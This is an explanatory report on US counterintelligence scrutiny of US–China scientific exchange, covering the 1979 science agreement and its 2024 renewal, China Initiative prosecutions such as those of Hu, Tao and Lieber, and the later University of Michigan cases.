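# Counterintelligence scrutiny of US–China scientific exchange, from the China Initiative to AI

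## US–China scientific exchange and what counterintelligence officers fear from it

Scientific exchange between the United States and China takes place mostly through students and scholars studying or working in the other country, and through researchers writing papers together. The two governments also run a smaller number of joint projects. The exchange grew for about four decades after the countries opened diplomatic relations in 1979. Since 2018 the US government has also treated it as a counterintelligence matter, meaning one that involves detecting and stopping spying by foreign states. The best-known result was the Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme of criminal cases that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Funding agencies, visa officers and export-control officials have acted on the same concern. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of the most sensitive fields,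 because both governments expect it to be militarily important.

### Students and joint papers

*U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) puts the number of Chinese students in American higher education at 254,458, down 4% from the previous year. About 114,000 were graduate students and 75,000 were undergraduates. Most of the others were recent graduates on Optional Practical Training, which lets them work in their field for a limited time after a degree. According to *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the total peaked at about 373,000 in 2019/20 and has fallen every year since. Childs's figure is almost a third below that peak.

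Very few Americans study in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports 469 American students in China in 2023, compared with 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States. Much of the official worry starts from this imbalance, since far more Chinese researchers have access to American laboratories than American researchers have to Chinese ones.

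China is also American scientists' most frequent foreign partner. In 2024, 23% of American articles with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one, compared with 15% for Britain, according to *Discovery* (2026), published by NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science. The Chinese share rose from 6% in 2003 to 27% in 2019 before declining, according to an earlier NCSES release, *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*.

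Counts of joint papers are less settled than shares. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for continued cooperation, reports about 55,000 joint papers in 2017 and 45,000 in 2022. That fall is hard to reconcile with the newer official figures, in which joint papers make up 23% of the nearly 240,000 internationally co-authored American articles of 2024, or roughly 55,000. The change in subject matter looks clearer. The Quincy Institute found that over a decade, joint work on advanced neural networks (the technology behind modern AI) fell by 54%, while joint work on seismic imaging rose by 42%.

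The picture of Chinese visitors learning from American hosts is also becoming outdated. Scientists based in China held 45% of leadership roles in joint studies in 2023, up from 30% in 2010, according to research described in Bloomberg's *China Closing In on US as Leader in Global Science, Study Shows* (2025).

### The 1979 agreement and its narrower renewal

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The United States wanted closer ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The agreement sets the terms on which government agencies sign their own accords, but doesn't mandate any particular project. The Congressional Research Service estimates that there are about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it,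 on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion. Information from the projects becomes public unless the two sides agree otherwise.

Supporters of the agreement point mainly to medicine. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the cooperation with a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with flu surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. Critics answer that China has been an unreliable partner and has gained more. The Congressional Research Service notes that China reportedly withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2017 US patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement, which China commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. The patent complaint is serious, but it concerns who profited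 from work that both governments had approved, not spying.

The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024, after two six-month extensions. On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a protocol that narrowed it and renewed it for five years from the date it lapsed.

The State Department described the new version as limited to basic research and said that it "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). That phrase does not name any fields, but the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* reported that the category includes AI and quantum computing, and Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, adds semiconductors. The magazine lists climate, oceanography, geology, and the collection of influenza and air-quality data among the fields that remain. The State Department's wording leaves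 open whether testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour would count as "development".

A less noticed change may matter as much: the old text encouraged cooperation among universities and individual scholars, while the new one applies only to work between the two governments. According to CSIS, American officials had always seen the agreement as covering only government work, but Chinese officials had read it as support for scientific contact in general. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a critique from a specialist legal blog, objects that the agreement no longer protects private participants, who are often more vulnerable in bad political times. It also reports that joint technological work now needs prior clearance within the US government. The agreement therefore excludes both AI as a field and the universities and companies that do most AI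 research.

The United States did get some things it wanted. Neither government may arbitrarily detain a participating scientist or stop one from leaving the country, and a new annex covers sharing data on equal terms. This did not satisfy opponents in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the signing an attempt to tie the next administration's hands (McKenzie 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) still described the agreement as a narrower but continuing framework.

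### How officials think the harm happens

American counterintelligence agencies describe a chain of events that starts when a student or visiting scholar from China joins a laboratory, or when a Chinese institution recruits a professor who already works in one. Officials say the visitor is sometimes an undercover intelligence or military officer. FBI (2020) warned universities that China was using visa programmes to send military officials who posed as students, and cited the case of Ye Yanqing, whom prosecutors accused of hiding her rank as an army lieutenant while she studied at Boston University.

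More often the person is a real scientist. The Department of Justice (2021) used the term "non-traditional collectors" for researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China co-opts into transferring technology. These researchers have no training as spies and may not think of what they are doing as spying.

Next the person learns or copies something, such as a dataset, source code, an unpublished result or the knack of making an experiment work. This then reaches China in luggage, by email, through a second job at a Chinese university, or in the memory of someone who moves home. Finally, a Chinese institution uses it, perhaps for the armed forces. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US agency that coordinates counterintelligence, has separate headings for talent recruitment programmes, research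 collaboration and the recruitment of students as spies. The centre's acting director, James Cangialosi, said adversaries were "increasingly exploiting" the openness of American universities, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Warns of Rising Export Control Risks for Academia, Researchers* (2025).

Officials rely on features of the Chinese system to connect these steps, above all the following.

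**Talent recruitment programmes** are Chinese state schemes that offer scientists abroad money, titles and laboratories in return for work in China, full-time or for part of the year. The Thousand Talents Plan is the most famous. Many countries recruit scientists, and joining such a programme was not in itself a crime in the cases that made these schemes notorious. The United States objects to the programmes' terms and secrecy. The Department of Justice asserted that they "reward individuals for stealing proprietary information", and an unclassified US bulletin, *Foreign Intelligence Entities' Recruitment Plans Target Cleared Academia*, describes them as part of a strategic effort to strengthen China's military and economy. Both statements come from agencies arguing that the programmes are a threat. A contract that pays a chemist to spend summers in Wuhan could involve theft, but it could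 equally involve ordinary research that the chemist ought to have reported.

**Military-civil fusion** is the Chinese state policy of moving technology between civilian institutions and the armed forces. Because of this policy, American officials worry that a result shared with a university engineering department could reach a weapons programme without anyone in the original collaboration intending it. In some cases the military link is clear. One defendant on the Justice Department's list pleaded guilty over the illegal export of $100,000 worth of goods to Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does extensive military research. The link is much harder to establish for most departments at most universities, and the policy alone does not show that any particular result reached the military.

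China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and it lets intelligence agencies request that help. American officials often cite it to argue that even a well-intentioned Chinese scientist could not refuse such a request. It is reasonable to worry about what Beijing could demand, but the law is weak evidence of what any individual has done. Because it applies equally to every Chinese citizen, it cannot help an investigator tell a risky visitor from a harmless one.

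The Department of Justice said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret cases had some connection to China. These figures make the threat hard to dismiss, but they cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, many of them about companies or computer hacking, and they don't show how common such conduct is among students or scholars. The FBI wrote in a brochure for universities, which used figures from March 2018, that the "vast majority" of the 1.4 million international students and professors on American campuses posed no threat.

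### The case for leaving research open

The United States had this argument earlier about the Soviet Union. In 1982, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this.

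President Ronald Reagan's administration based a policy on that finding. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it, and agencies should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

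The directive is meant to make agencies choose between classifying research and leaving it open, and to prevent cases where research is officially open but officials discourage scientists from discussing it with the wrong people. Classification is expensive and slow, and it keeps out most foreign researchers, so an agency has to be fairly sure that a project is dangerous before classifying it.

NSDD-189 does, however, let agencies impose other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them, so Congress can create the grey zone by law. An early critique, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole for renewed control. Universities still rely on the directive. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guidance page updated in 2025, takes its definition from it. Practice has become harder to reconcile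 with the directive. In May 2026, Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* reported that parts of the National Institutes of Health were privately telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even when all the work took place in the United States.

NSDD-189 has two limits that matter for AI. First, it covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, but companies fund much of the most advanced AI work themselves and keep a good part of it secret. Second, it defines fundamental research as work that scientists normally publish, regardless of how useful the result might be to a rival. A published method for training more powerful models therefore counts as fundamental research, just as a paper on earthquakes does.

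### Theft, undisclosed ties and lawful learning

Arguments about Chinese scientists often run together kinds of conduct that differ in law and in the damage they do.

Theft means taking something the owner has kept secret. For example, Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who worked as hospital researchers in Ohio, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets about the treatment of childhood diseases and sell them in China. Chen received 30 months in prison and Zhou received 33.

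An undisclosed tie is a foreign job, grant or contract that a researcher hides from an employer or a government funder. Prosecutors charged Charles Lieber, who had chaired Harvard's chemistry department, with making false statements about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. They did not charge him with passing secrets. Concealment can matter a great deal, because a funder cannot judge a conflict of interest it does not know about. It may also be how a theft begins. The Department of Justice listed concealment and theft cases together on its China Initiative page, although proof that a scientist lied about a contract does not show that any technology left the country.

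Lawful learning, which universities exist to provide, may well be the largest of the three transfers. The Congressional Research Service calls the study of Chinese students and scholars in the United States "central to China's S&T advances". Someone who earns a doctorate in machine learning in California, reads the published literature and takes a job in Shenzhen has broken no law, so long as nobody handed over controlled technology along the way. Officials who want to slow China's progress therefore have a motive to restrict legal conduct. They can't do this through prosecution, so they need visa rules and export controls, which don't depend on anyone's guilt. The United States also benefits from the exchange, since many of these graduates stay for years and do their best work in American laboratories.

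### Restricted-party lists, and two kinds of AI research

A university that wants to work with a Chinese partner usually cannot investigate the partner's military connections itself, but it can check restricted-party lists, which name foreign organisations with which the US government limits dealings. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, and the Treasury keeps lists of people and organisations under financial sanctions. The consequences differ from list to list, and a listing rarely forbids all contact. An institution that appears on none of the lists may still do military work.

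These lists name organisations, so they do not distinguish between research topics, and in AI that distinction could be important. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources, such as a new training method that produces an equally skilled programming model with half the computing power. AI safety research tries to make systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, or to measure their risks, for example by testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The labels describe what the work is for, and some results serve both purposes.

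A rival would gain a direct advantage from obtaining the training method, but might use the test mostly to build safer systems, which could be good for everyone. The chain of events that counterintelligence officers fear, however, begins with access to a laboratory. A visiting scholar working on the test may share an office, a computing cluster and a lunch table with the people developing the training method.

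## Criminal cases against researchers, from the China Initiative to 2026

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. It told prosecutors and the FBI to use existing law to give priority to China-linked hacking, trade-secret theft and economic espionage (stealing trade secrets for a foreign government), and it named universities among the places to look. Many of the resulting cases caused little controversy. Ambrose (2022) explains in *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* that the cases against academics were controversial because few alleged theft or spying. They mostly accused scientists of hiding ties to Chinese institutions.

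### How investigators built a case

An investigation could start from very little evidence. In 2018 an FBI agent in Tennessee received a tip about Anming Hu, an engineering professor, but later could not remember its source. The agent searched for Hu on Google and found a Chinese press release which, in Google's translation, appeared to connect him to a talent recruitment programme. That was enough to open an economic espionage case. In Kansas, the FBI took up a tip about the chemist Franklin Tao from a visiting scholar who, according to Tao's lawyers, was trying to extort money from him. Other leads came from airport searches or from grant files, which the National Institutes of Health and other funders were checking for undisclosed foreign support.

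Investigators then compared what a researcher had done in China with what he or she had reported in the United States. Chinese university web pages, contracts, emails and bank records could reveal a second job or a talent award. Grant applications, conflict-of-interest forms and tax returns showed whether the researcher had disclosed it. Agents usually interviewed the researcher too. Lying to a federal agent can be a crime even if the conduct it conceals was legal, so researchers were sometimes charged over what they said in the interview.

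Investigators took the same approach to visiting students. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling*, published in September 2021, describes the case of Guan Lei, a computer science student visiting the University of California, Los Angeles. FBI agents followed Guan for days, read personal emails and ran DNA tests on a hard drive from a dumpster. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Guan came from the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, and Guan's supervisor there appeared in photographs in full uniform. But they could not establish espionage, and prosecutors instead charged Guan with visa fraud, lying about military ties and destroying evidence. Guan's supervisor in Los Angeles told the FBI that Guan worked with public data and wrote the group's most advanced code, so anyone stealing code would have stolen it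 from Guan.

Guan spent more than eight months in jail. In July 2021 the department dropped that case and four similar ones within two days. By then, FBI analysts had concluded in internal reports that belonging to the Chinese military's civilian service was an unreliable sign that someone was hiding military ties, and an even weaker sign of technology transfer.

### What prosecutors had to prove

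The charges differ a good deal in what they require.

| Charge | What prosecutors had to prove | Difficulty in university cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret theft or economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took information that its owner kept secret and that had value because it was secret. Economic espionage also requires intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit a foreign government. | Academics publish most of what they find, so there is often no secret to steal. |
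| Wire fraud | The defendant intended to defraud someone of money or property, used a material lie to do it, and sent an electronic message across state lines. | The agency usually received the research it had paid for. |
| False statements | The defendant knowingly and wilfully made a false, material statement in a matter within the federal government's authority. | Disclosure rules were often unclear, and an agency might not have cared about the answer. |
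| Tax and foreign-account offences | The defendant left foreign income off a tax return, or failed to report a foreign bank account, and did so wilfully. | Bank records can prove these offences, but they are not evidence of spying. |

A statement is "material" if it could have influenced the decision of the person who received it. A professor's failure to list a summer job in Beijing on a form is material only if the agency might have acted differently had it known about the job.

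Wire fraud appealed to prosecutors because it carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with five for most false statements, and because researchers submit grant applications electronically. They argued that the scientist had obtained the grant by deception, because the agency would not have awarded it had it known about the Chinese job. The theory's weakness is that fraud is a crime against property. If NASA pays for a study of nanomaterials and receives a competent one, it has lost the chance to make a fully informed choice, but it is hard to say what else it has lost. Two trial judges did not accept that the government had proved a scheme to take property.

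Courts might decide those cases somewhat differently today. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), a case about a painting contractor, the Supreme Court held that someone who wins a contract through material lies can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause the customer financial loss. That weakens the defense argument that the agency got the research it paid for. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the researcher meant to deceive and that the omission mattered to the funder, and they had trouble proving each of these in the cases against academics.

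### Hu, Chen, Tao and Lieber

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. Agents followed him and his son for 21 months without finding evidence of espionage. They had also asked him to spy on China for the United States, and he had refused. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They relied on the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that bars NASA from spending money on joint work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Hu taught part-time at the Beijing University of Technology while working on NASA grants. According to the indictment, he concealed the teaching job and so caused the University of Tennessee to certify falsely that it was obeying the law.

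The evidence that Hu knew of any violation was weak. NASA had stated in an internal circular, but not in its grants manual, its view that "China" included Chinese universities. A grant administrator at Hu's university had emailed Hu that the restriction did not apply to faculty. At the trial in June 2021, the FBI agent admitted falsely accusing Hu of being a spy. The jury deadlocked. The department announced that it would retry Hu, but on 9 September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count, finding that no rational jury could see a scheme to defraud NASA. A NASA investigator had testified that the grant money went to the university and that there was no evidence Hu took any of it to China. Hu returned to the laboratory in February 2022, two years after the arrest.

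In January 2021, agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors alleged that Chen had left Chinese affiliations off a 2017 application to the Department of Energy, but they dropped the case a year later, before it reached a jury. According to Ambrose, statements by an Energy Department official led to the dismissal. Chen has argued that prosecutors failed to obtain and hand over evidence that the department did not expect scientists to disclose such activities. If the department had not asked for the information, leaving it out could hardly have been a material lie. Prosecutors could have found this out before the arrest by asking the department. Chen also blamed the department, writing in Science that it "should have spoken up when it counted".

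The case against Franklin Tao, a chemistry professor at the University of Kansas, lasted five years. Prosecutors first charged him in 2019 with hiding a position at a Chinese university from his employer and from federal funders, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. In April 2022 a jury acquitted him of half the fraud counts but convicted him on the others and on one count of making a false statement to the University of Kansas. That September the trial judge threw out the fraud convictions. Thomas (2022) reports in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* that the judge did so because prosecutors could not show that Tao had schemed to deprive the agencies or the university of anything of value.

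The judge let the false-statement conviction stand, and in January 2023 sentenced Tao to time served. In July 2024 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit voted two to one to reverse it, Tao's last remaining conviction. Tao had made the statement on a form for the university, and the majority found too little evidence that it could have affected any funding decision by the two agencies.

The case against Charles Lieber was much stronger. The Harvard chemist had signed a contract with the Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month. He was also receiving millions of dollars in American grants. He denied taking part in the talent plan when Defense Department investigators asked him directly, and did not report his Chinese income or a Chinese bank account to the tax authorities. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts after less than three hours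 of deliberation. None of the charges was for fraud, so prosecutors had to prove that he had lied, but not that a funder had lost anything. He had already admitted much of the lying to FBI agents on video.

In April 2023 the judge sentenced Lieber to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. The conviction left him with few prospects at American universities, and in 2025 he moved to Shenzhen and became a professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school there. The prosecution may therefore have helped move to China the expertise that the initiative was supposed to protect, although Lieber's earlier contract shows he was willing to work for Chinese institutions well before he was charged.

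Two further cases ended in smaller convictions. Zhengdong Cheng, a materials scientist at Texas A&M University, admitted making false statements to NASA, and prosecutors dropped the fraud and conspiracy charges in return. Cheng agreed to a sentence of 13 months, already served, and to repay an $86,876 grant and pay a $20,000 fine. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, received a year's probation and a $600 fine for not reporting a Chinese bank account. Prosecutors had asked for a year in prison. A jury acquitted Xiao of lying to the National Science Foundation, and the judge had already dismissed two fraud charges. In these six cases, prosecutors obtained some convictions for lying or for tax offences, but no lasting conviction for fraud.

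### How many cases there were

The Justice Department told the Los Angeles Times in September 2021 that the China Initiative had brought 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and won four convictions. The government produced no evidence of economic espionage or of theft of trade secrets or intellectual property in any of those four cases. The department separately counted 16 prosecutions for economic espionage and trade-secret theft since November 2018, with another four convictions or guilty pleas.

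Three months later, journalists at MIT Technology Review published a count of 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021), a law firm's digest for clients, quotes their finding that the government had convicted fewer than a third of the defendants. The other prosecutions had not all failed, because some defendants were still awaiting trial and others were hackers or officials in China who will probably never appear in an American court.

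The counts of 12 and 77 differ mostly because they covered different things. The journalists included every case they could identify as part of the initiative, from hacking to illegal exports, and a single indictment could name several defendants. The department's figure of 12 covered only academic institutions. There was also no official definition of a China Initiative case. The closest thing was the department's web page of examples, which it edited.

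APA Justice, an advocacy group that follows prosecutions of Asian American scientists, describes one set of edits in late 2021 in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. The department removed the cases of Hu, Guan and five other researchers from its online report, all of which had ended in acquittal or dismissal. Anyone who counted cases from the report after that would have overestimated prosecutors' success. The group's own list had 24 academics and government scientists, with nine acquittals or dismissals.

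Even the figure of 12 looks low. The Los Angeles Times described seven failed prosecutions of researchers by that September, and Lieber, Chen, Tao, Cheng and Xiao were still awaiting an outcome. With the four convictions, that makes 16 cases. The department had probably left out the visiting researchers it charged with visa fraud. The discrepancy is small, but it greatly changes any success rate for the university cases.

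### The profiling charge and the department's defence

Critics accused the department of choosing suspects by ethnicity. Nearly 90% of the defendants in the MIT Technology Review count were of Chinese heritage. That figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the Chinese state recruits heavily among people with family or professional ties to China, so an unbiased programme aimed at Chinese espionage would also charge many of them.

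Conviction rates are more informative. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. According to MIT Technology Review, he found that prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act disproportionately against people of Chinese heritage, yet won convictions against a markedly smaller share of them than of other defendants. This suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against defendants of Chinese heritage, since equally strong evidence should lead to similar conviction rates. The rate could also be lower because defendants who have gone back to China cannot be tried, but the pattern fits what came out in court about Hu.

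Kim also found that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets for China's benefit, well below the department's figure of about 80% for its economic espionage prosecutions. Kim's figure covers a longer period and includes ordinary trade-secret theft as well as theft for a foreign government, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Michael German, a former FBI agent at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, had a different explanation for the weak cases. He told the Los Angeles Times that officials were under pressure to produce China-related indictments to match the political rhetoric. That pressure would explain the weak cases even if no agent disliked Chinese people.

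The department argued in its defence that the threat was large and that prosecutions showed only part of it. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in April 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage investigations that led back to the Chinese government, 1,300% more than several years before. Nobody outside the government can check that number, and an open investigation does not prove a crime, as Hu's case shows. Still, the department did win convictions for theft, including those of the hospital researchers in Ohio who sold secrets about childhood diseases. Prosecutors later charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI technology. Theft could be proved in such cases because the secrets belonged to someone who had tried to protect them.

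### Why the department ended the programme

Matthew Olsen took over the Justice Department's National Security Division in late 2021 and began reviewing the China Initiative almost at once. In a speech on 23 February 2022, published as *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), Olsen said the initiative was "not the right approach" and that a broader strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would replace it.

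Ambrose reports that Olsen found no racial bias in the department's work, and in the speech Olsen attributed its actions to "genuine national security concerns". He objected to the label because grouping cases under China's name had helped create a perception that the department used a lower standard for conduct linked to China, or viewed people with ties to the country differently. He thought this did practical damage by alienating communities that the Chinese government targets and whose help investigators need. Scientists had also told him that the grant-fraud cases were creating a chilling atmosphere in American research.

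Under new rules for university cases, Olsen's division would supervise the investigations and weigh the evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national or economic security. The cases against Hu, Chen and Tao had failed on these points. Civil or administrative penalties might be enough where the security link was weak. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission and settled the matter with their funder would be less likely to face charges.

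Olsen did not apply this to the cases already under way. Asked about them, he said "we continue to stand behind them", according to WFDD (2022), a public radio station. Tao went on trial a month later. Olsen also did not address the complaints of researchers such as Chen, who wanted an inquiry into prosecutors' conduct.

Former officials largely agreed about the name. David Laufman, who once ran the department's counterintelligence section, called its retirement "long overdue" and said the department could pursue the Chinese threat without it. Republicans in Congress were angrier about the decision, which Senator Marco Rubio said showed a failure to understand the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group*, an article in the Michigan Star, a conservative news site, cited Lieber's conviction and eight other cases from 2021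 that the department itself had listed as successes. Some House members later tried to revive the initiative through a spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year, but lawmakers removed the provision after 82 civil rights organisations opposed it.

### The University of Michigan cases

Prosecutions of Chinese researchers continued after the China Initiative ended, and since 2023 many have involved the University of Michigan. Terrill (2026), in *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*, reports that federal prosecutors have charged 12 Chinese nationals linked to the university in national security cases. Prosecutors accused five of photographing military equipment, five of smuggling research material, one of voting illegally and one of lying about making military drones.

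The military photography case began under President Joe Biden. In August 2023 five students visited Camp Grayling, a military site in northern Michigan, while thousands of people were there for summer drills. Michigan Public (2024) reports that prosecutors charged the five with misleading investigators about the trip and agreeing to clear photos from their phones, but not over the visit itself. None of the five was in custody when the charges became public.

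The smuggling cases started in June 2025 with Yunqing Jian, a plant scientist, and Jian's boyfriend Zunyong Liu, who worked at a university in China. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Nationals Charged with Conspiracy and Smuggling a Dangerous Biological Pathogen* says Liu carried samples of Fusarium graminearum through Detroit's airport to study them in the laboratory where Jian worked. The fungus attacks wheat, barley, maize and rice, and the department said the scientific literature classifies it as a potential agroterrorism weapon. The complaint also said Jian had received Chinese government money for research on the fungus and that Jian's devices held evidence of loyalty to the Communist Party. Jerome Gorgon, the US attorney in Detroit, called the matter one "of the gravest national security concerns".

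By November the prosecution was saying much less about agroterrorism. Jian pleaded guilty to smuggling and to lying to investigators. Michigan Public's *Chinese scientist pleads guilty in US smuggling case* (2025) reports that the prosecutor spoke in court of potential "devastating harm" without elaborating, and told the judge "I don't have evidence that she had evil intent." The government asked for two years in prison, four times the maximum recommended by the sentencing guidelines. The judge called the case "very strange" and sentenced Jian to the five months she had already served. The government then deported her.

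Scientists need a permit to import this fungus, the university had none, and Jian admitted asking a colleague to send biological material hidden in a book. But the fungus is already common in American fields, and Roger Innes, an Indiana University biologist who examined the evidence for the defence, saw no risk to farmers and no attempt to make a more virulent strain. Jian told the court that pressure to produce results had led to the rule-breaking. Even so, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced for Smuggling* calls the outcome a "small but important measure against secret biological threats from China".

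Another group of cases involved roundworms. According to the Department of Justice, Chengxuan Han, a doctoral student from Wuhan, sent four packages of concealed biological material to people connected with a Michigan laboratory before arriving there in June 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, reports that one package held plasmids (small rings of DNA from bacteria) in an envelope inside a book. Han pleaded no contest, spent three months in jail and was deported.

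In November 2025 prosecutors charged three scholars from the same laboratory. They accused Xu Bai and Fengfan Zhang of conspiring with Han and accused Zhiyong Zhang of lying to customs officers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Chinese National Scholars from University of Michigan Laboratory Charged*, the university had opened an internal investigation and dismissed the three after they refused to attend a mandatory meeting. The dismissals made them liable to removal from the country. They rebooked their flights home, missed one from Detroit, and met customs officers when they tried to leave from New York. Gorgon said the men belonged to a "long and alarming pattern" of crimes by Chinese nationals "under the cover of the University of Michigan".

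The three spent more than three months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 5 February 2026 at the Justice Department's request. Defence lawyers told the Associated Press that the Chinese consulate in Chicago had intervened. In Michigan Public's *3 UM scientists were charged in worm smuggling scheme* (2026), one of them recalls a phone call about "serious talks" between the two governments over the case. The US attorney's office would not comment on China's role or on why it had dropped the charges. If the lawyers are right, officials traded away a case they had publicly called a threat to collective security, and it is hard to believe they would have done so if they had thought the men were dangerous.

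The drone case has the clearest military link. According to the May 2026 complaint, Chuan Wang came to Michigan in 2012 to study flexible aircraft wings and later co-founded a company that makes drones for the Chinese armed forces. Investigators say that Wang's phone held thousands of design and sales documents and confirmation of a payment from the Chinese military's Special Weapons Bureau. Prosecutors accuse Wang of denying this work to customs officers in 2023. If the allegations are true, the case looks much like what counterintelligence officials fear, in which a visiting researcher studies wing design and then builds military aircraft. But Wang is charged with making false statements, and Terrill's account of the complaint includes no mention of Wang taking controlled technology from Michigan.

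After the arrests, the Education Department opened an investigation of the university in July 2025, according to Michigan Public's *University of Michigan faces federal investigation after arrest of 2 Chinese scientists* (2025).

### The death of Danhao Wang

Danhao Wang, a 31-year-old semiconductor researcher at Michigan, died in March 2026, shortly after federal agents questioned him. Xin (2026), in *What happened before Chinese scientist Wang Danhao took his life*, reports that Wang had worked there since 2022, had secured a faculty post at the University of Science and Technology of China, and planned to return in May and marry that summer.

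The fullest account of the questioning comes from a campus police report that the Detroit Free Press obtained under freedom-of-information law. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) carried a summary by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Two Homeland Security agents went to Wang's home at about 8 a.m. on 18 March. One of them spoke with Wang outside for about ten minutes, then suggested meeting another day because of the cold. Wang preferred to continue, so they went to a café and talked for another half hour before Wang left freely. The next night Wang told a friend about the interview and said a lawyer had not thought it serious. The friend could see that Wang was distressed. Later that night Wang fell from an upper floor inside a university building and died in hospital. The local medical examiner ruled the death a suicide.

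Accounts of Wang's last minutes differ. The police report mentions a conversation with the friend about a research paper, while an earlier newspaper story, drawing on the autopsy report, described an argument on the phone. The agents' names are blacked out in the police report, and as of September 2026 the US government had not publicly explained what it wanted from Wang. According to Atwood's *Chinese researcher dies after alleged questioning by feds*, the Chinese consulate called the questioning hostile. Beijing demanded a full investigation and an end to what it called discriminatory law enforcement. The police report, as summarized here, does not describe a hostile interview, but forty minutes with federal agents could still frighten a Chinese scientist at a university where several colleagues had recently gone to jail. It is unclear from the evidence how far the interview contributed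 to Wang's death.

### The claim of a second China Initiative

In June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told an Asian American Scholar Forum panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026) reports in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* that Fisher had seen a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Some of Fisher's clients had their homes searched, and border officers stopped others. Fisher said most of the investigations had not led to charges.

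In March 2025 the FBI and Homeland Security searched two homes connected with XiaoFeng Wang, a prominent cybersecurity professor at Indiana University, which dismissed Wang the same day. Wang's lawyer said soon afterwards that no charges were pending (Vicens, *Cybersecurity professor targeted by FBI has not been detained, lawyer says*). Samson (2026) reports in *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* that officers arrested Youhuang Xiang, a biologist at the same university, in Chicago in November 2025 on accusations of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing Communist Party membership. Xiang spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April and was then deported.

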